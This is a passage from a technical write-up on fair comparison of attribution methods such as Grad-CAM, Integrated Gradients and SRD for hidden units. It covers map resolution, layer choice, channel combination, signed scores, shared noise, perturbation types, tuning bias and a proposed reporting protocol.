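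Coarse maps can score better because averaging removes noise. Suppose all pixels in an 8 × 8 block are equally important, and a map adds independent noise to each pixel with eight times the variance of the true importances. The noise cuts the map's correlation with the test to a third of what a noise-free map would reach. Averaging the scores within each block divides the noise variance by 64 and raises the correlation to 94% of the noise-free value. A grid that is too coarse mixes the object with its background, which may be why SRD did worse at 7 × 7 than at 28 × 28.

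The table doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because SRD gets its coarser maps by stopping at a later layer. To separate the effects of resolution and layer, a researcher could average the full-resolution map within 8 × 8 blocks and repeat the test. If Fidelity rose to about 0.2, noise would explain most of the gap.

For a fair comparison, the researcher should average every map down to the coarsest grid in the study and keep or replace whole blocks of pixels. This discards any correct fine detail, so the full-resolution methods are worth comparing separately as well. The grid also has to be fine enough for the unit's receptive field. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels, so if the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, the map can't show much about which pixels mattered.

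### The layer where the map stops

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of a classifier above its last convolutional layer, while gradient methods usually trace the score all the way down to the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM therefore has a much easier task. To compare methods on the same task, they split the network into two parts:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big).$$

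Each method attributes the output to positions in $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$, with $f_{\text{pre}}$ treated as fixed preprocessing. Every method was applied at the input, at a middle layer and at the last layer that still has a spatial grid.

On ordinary grids of four photographs, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM when all three used the last layer. Grad-CAM did poorly at early layers. Much of its usual advantage over these two methods therefore comes from using the last layer.

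Resolution also accounts for some of the difference between methods. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients on VGG11 with a kernel 257 pixels wide, and the maps then located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at its usual layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, which means they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

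The same blur improved gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which centres each channel's values around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this centring effectively randomises the signs of the contributions. Applying one smoothing step to all maps can therefore still favour some methods.

For a hidden unit, the researcher has to match both the layer that contains the unit and the layer where the map stops. Suppose one method attributes a token in layer 20 of a transformer to pixels, and another attributes it to tokens in layer 10. Drawing the second map on the photograph assumes that each layer-10 token still represents the patch at its position. Attention may have made that false, so the drawing can mislead in the same way as labelling a feature by where it fires. The researcher can either trace both maps to the pixels or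 stop both at layer 10 and replace the hidden vectors there with another vector, such as the layer's average. Because the second test replaces vectors instead of pixels, its results aren't comparable with those of pixel tests.

Comparing each method at its best layer can help someone choose a tool, but it can't establish which attribution rule is better.

### Combining the channels of a target vector

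When the target is a PFV, a neuron-by-neuron method needs a rule for combining its channel scores. The table uses the earlier example, in which position a has the scores (1, −1) and position b has (0.4, 0.4), and adds two rules: the sum of the positive values and the Euclidean length. Kim and colleagues use the Euclidean length to combine AttnLRP's channel scores for each token.

| Rule | Position a | Position b | Ranked first |
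|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.8 | b |
| Sum of positive values | 1 | 0.8 | a |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 | a |
| Euclidean length | 1.41 | 0.57 | a |

If these numbers are also the positions' contributions to a linear target, the target is their sum, (1.4, −0.6). Keeping only a gives a relative distance of 0.37 from the target, and keeping only b gives 0.93. A preservation test would therefore rank a higher, and a method whose values are combined by signed sum would fail the test because of how they were combined.

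Absolute values can also give the wrong ranking. Suppose three positions contribute (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to the target (0, 1). Both the signed and the absolute sum rank the first position above the third. But keeping only the first gives a relative distance of 2.24, while keeping only the third reproduces the target exactly.

A better option is to give every method the same single number to explain. One candidate is the part of the perturbed vector $a'$ that lies along the original vector $a$:

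$$s = \frac{\langle a', a\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The researcher holds $a$ fixed and attributes $s$, which is equivalent to weighting each channel's relevance by the target's value in that channel. For a linear target, the results equal SRD's shares, which are 0.86 for a and 0.14 for b in the first example, and 0, 0 and 1 in the second. The right position ranks first in both. This rule can still miss a position that is needed only to cancel part of another, as in the earlier example with the pieces (1, 1) and (0, −1).

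### Signed and absolute scores

Negative scores require a similar choice, between ranking by signed score and ranking by absolute score, even when the target is a single neuron. Suppose four patches contribute 6, −5, 2 and 1 to a linear unit, for an activation of 4, and the mask can keep two. Ranking by signed score keeps the 6 and the 2 and raises the activation to 8. Ranking by absolute score keeps the 6 and the −5 and lowers it to 1. The absolute ranking does better on a preservation test because it changes the activation by 3 rather than 4, but the signed ranking does better on a test that rewards a high activation.

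Some methods give scores without signs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses rank correlation to compare attribution methods for SAE features in the language model GPT-2 small. For its nonlinear probe, it compares absolute scores because the raw saliency scores have no direction. Two methods then count as agreeing on a feature even if one gives it a score of 3 and the other gives it −3.

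The same paper leaves out features with a probe score of zero because including them would inflate the agreement. Pixels outside a unit's receptive field cause the same problem, since gradient maps and SRD both give them a value of zero. Researchers who compare maps by rank correlation should therefore include only pixels inside the field.

The sign convention can also affect one measure but not another. Kim and colleagues tested SRD with and without the negative class contributions at the last hidden layer. On VGG16, dropping them raised the share of positive attribution on the object from 0.404 to 0.561, while Fidelity barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.069. For signed methods, it is therefore best to report both the signed and absolute rankings, and to use the absolute ranking for comparisons with methods that have no signs.

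### Reading the unit before or after its ReLU

A ReLU hides any change below zero, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose a two-channel vector is (3, −2) before the ReLU. Mask A changes it to (3, −6) and mask B changes it to (2, −2). Before the ReLU, the changes are 4 for A and 1 for B, so B is better. After the ReLU, the original vector and A's vector are both (3, 0) and B's is (2, 0), so the changes are 0 for A and 1 for B, and A appears better.

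The value after the ReLU shows whether the layers above receive the same input. The value before the ReLU shows more about how well the mask preserved the evidence, including evidence against the unit. SRD explains the vector before the ReLU, so its map credits pixels that produced the −2, and a test that reads only the value after the ReLU ignores them. The researcher should report both values for every method.

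Scores from networks with different activation functions aren't comparable. Kim and colleagues trained six versions of ResNet50, each with a different activation function, on small photographs. SRD had the highest Fidelity in all six, but its score ranged from 0.065 with leaky ReLU to 0.214 with ELU.

### Noise draws and perturbation types

Random replacements in these tests go back to at least 2015, when Samek, Binder and colleagues considered four ways to replace part of an image, two of which draw random colours (*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*). Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used a constant colour, noise and blur (*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*).

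Competing methods should use the same noise image, just as a map and its random masks should, so that none scores better because of a lucky draw. Suppose two masks each replace 9,000 pixels, with 8,000 in common, and a linear unit gives every pixel equal weight. If each mask has its own noise image, the noise in the difference between the two activations comes from 18,000 independent draws. Using a shared image cancels the noise from the 8,000 common pixels, which leaves 2,000 draws and makes the standard deviation a third as large. Separate noise images would need nine times as many runs to reach the same precision.

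To give each method the same noise, the code should draw a full noise image and then apply each mask to it. If the code draws values only for the replaced pixels, two masks with different outlines will put the same random numbers in different places, even when the random seed is the same.

Papers need to report results for different perturbation types separately. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings in insertion and deletion tests are highly sensitive to the replacement. Yet some papers report only an average. For example, *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages each metric in its main ImageNet comparison over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements.

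An average can hide a reversal, as in Nieradzik and colleagues' results for Integrated Gradients and Blur Integrated Gradients. The first uses a black image as its baseline, and the second uses a blurred version of the photograph.

| Insertion into | Integrated Gradients | Blur Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.532 | 0.521 |
| Blurred image | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Average of the two | 0.622 | 0.640 |

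Each method does better when the test's replacement matches its own baseline, but the evidence that matching gives an advantage is weak. The gaps are small compared with the variation between networks and datasets, and Blur Integrated Gradients also did better in a deletion test with black pixels. Still, the averages alone do not show that the order of the methods changed.

Averaging raw changes also gives the most disruptive perturbation the most weight. In the four-pixel example, Gaussian replacement accounts for more than two-thirds of the sum of mask A's squared changes under the three replacements. Researchers who need a single summary should average scores already normalised by random masks, and report the separate scores beside the average.

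### Methods fitted to the test

A method that optimises the test's own score can score well without producing a good explanation, as the EQO masks showed. The researcher should therefore evaluate it with a perturbation not used in the optimisation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the area under insertion and deletion curves. It evaluates its methods with two choices of perturbation and measures how much the scores depend on that choice.

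The new perturbation has to differ enough from the old one. For a mask fitted with zeros, Gaussian replacement is a better choice than sign inversion, because sign inversion ranks masks in the same order as zeroing when the unit is linear.

Adjusting a method's settings is a weaker form of fitting. SmoothGrad, for example, averages over noisy copies of the image, so it needs a noise level. Nieradzik and colleagues tried four levels from 0.01 to 0.5 on an example image. The highest level scored best on the deletion test, while the lowest scored best on their own test. They consider the lowest correct because its map looks best, which is weak evidence, but the disagreement shows how much the choice of test can affect the settings a method is compared with.

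Trying many settings also inflates the best setting's measured score. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.037 too high on average. Researchers who try 20 settings for their own method, but run an equally good method once with default settings, would then seem to have the better method. They can avoid this by trying the same number of settings for every method, choosing among them on one set of images and reporting results on another.

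### A reporting protocol

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a model's output among its input features. The checklist covers some of the choices above. The table gives a short protocol for preservation tests on hidden units, with the nearest checklist item beside each rule.

| Choice | Rule for a fair comparison | Nearest item in Sarpong and Commey |
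|---|---|---|
| Target | same unit, same reading before or after the ReLU, same single number for a vector | the model and the number explained |
| Map | same final layer and grid, with the treatment of signs stated | what counts as a feature, plus any smoothing, clipping or removal of signs |
| Budget | same kept areas, counted within the receptive field, with ties broken at random | none |
| Replacement | same pixel scale, clipping and noise level, with one result per perturbation type | the attribution method's own baseline and perturbations |
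| Noise | same noise images for every method | random seeds, sample sizes and variance |
| Chance level | same random masks, with paired differences | a check with randomised weights or labels |
| Tuning | same number of settings tried, and a final test on new images and a new perturbation | none |

Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state their choices, but a comparison of methods also requires those choices to match. Their separate procedure for investigating disagreement between two methods comes closer to this. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same quantity at the same feature granularity, then compares their baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and then measures each method's approximation error. The disagreement counts as substantive only if all of these match.

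One of Sarpong and Commey's example reports gives too little detail about the test itself. It describes Integrated Gradients on an image classifier and states the baseline, the number of integration steps and an insertion area of 0.74. It doesn't state the replacement used in the insertion test or the area for a random order, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. They place mechanistic interpretability outside their scope, which explains why they have no rule for combining the channels of a hidden vector. They offer the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

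Two of their requirements would be worth adding to the protocol: a measure of how stable the map is under small changes to the input, and a statement of the method's known failures. The researcher should also choose the main measure of success before running the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines cases where published definitions of faithfulness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could choose which explanation ranks higher.
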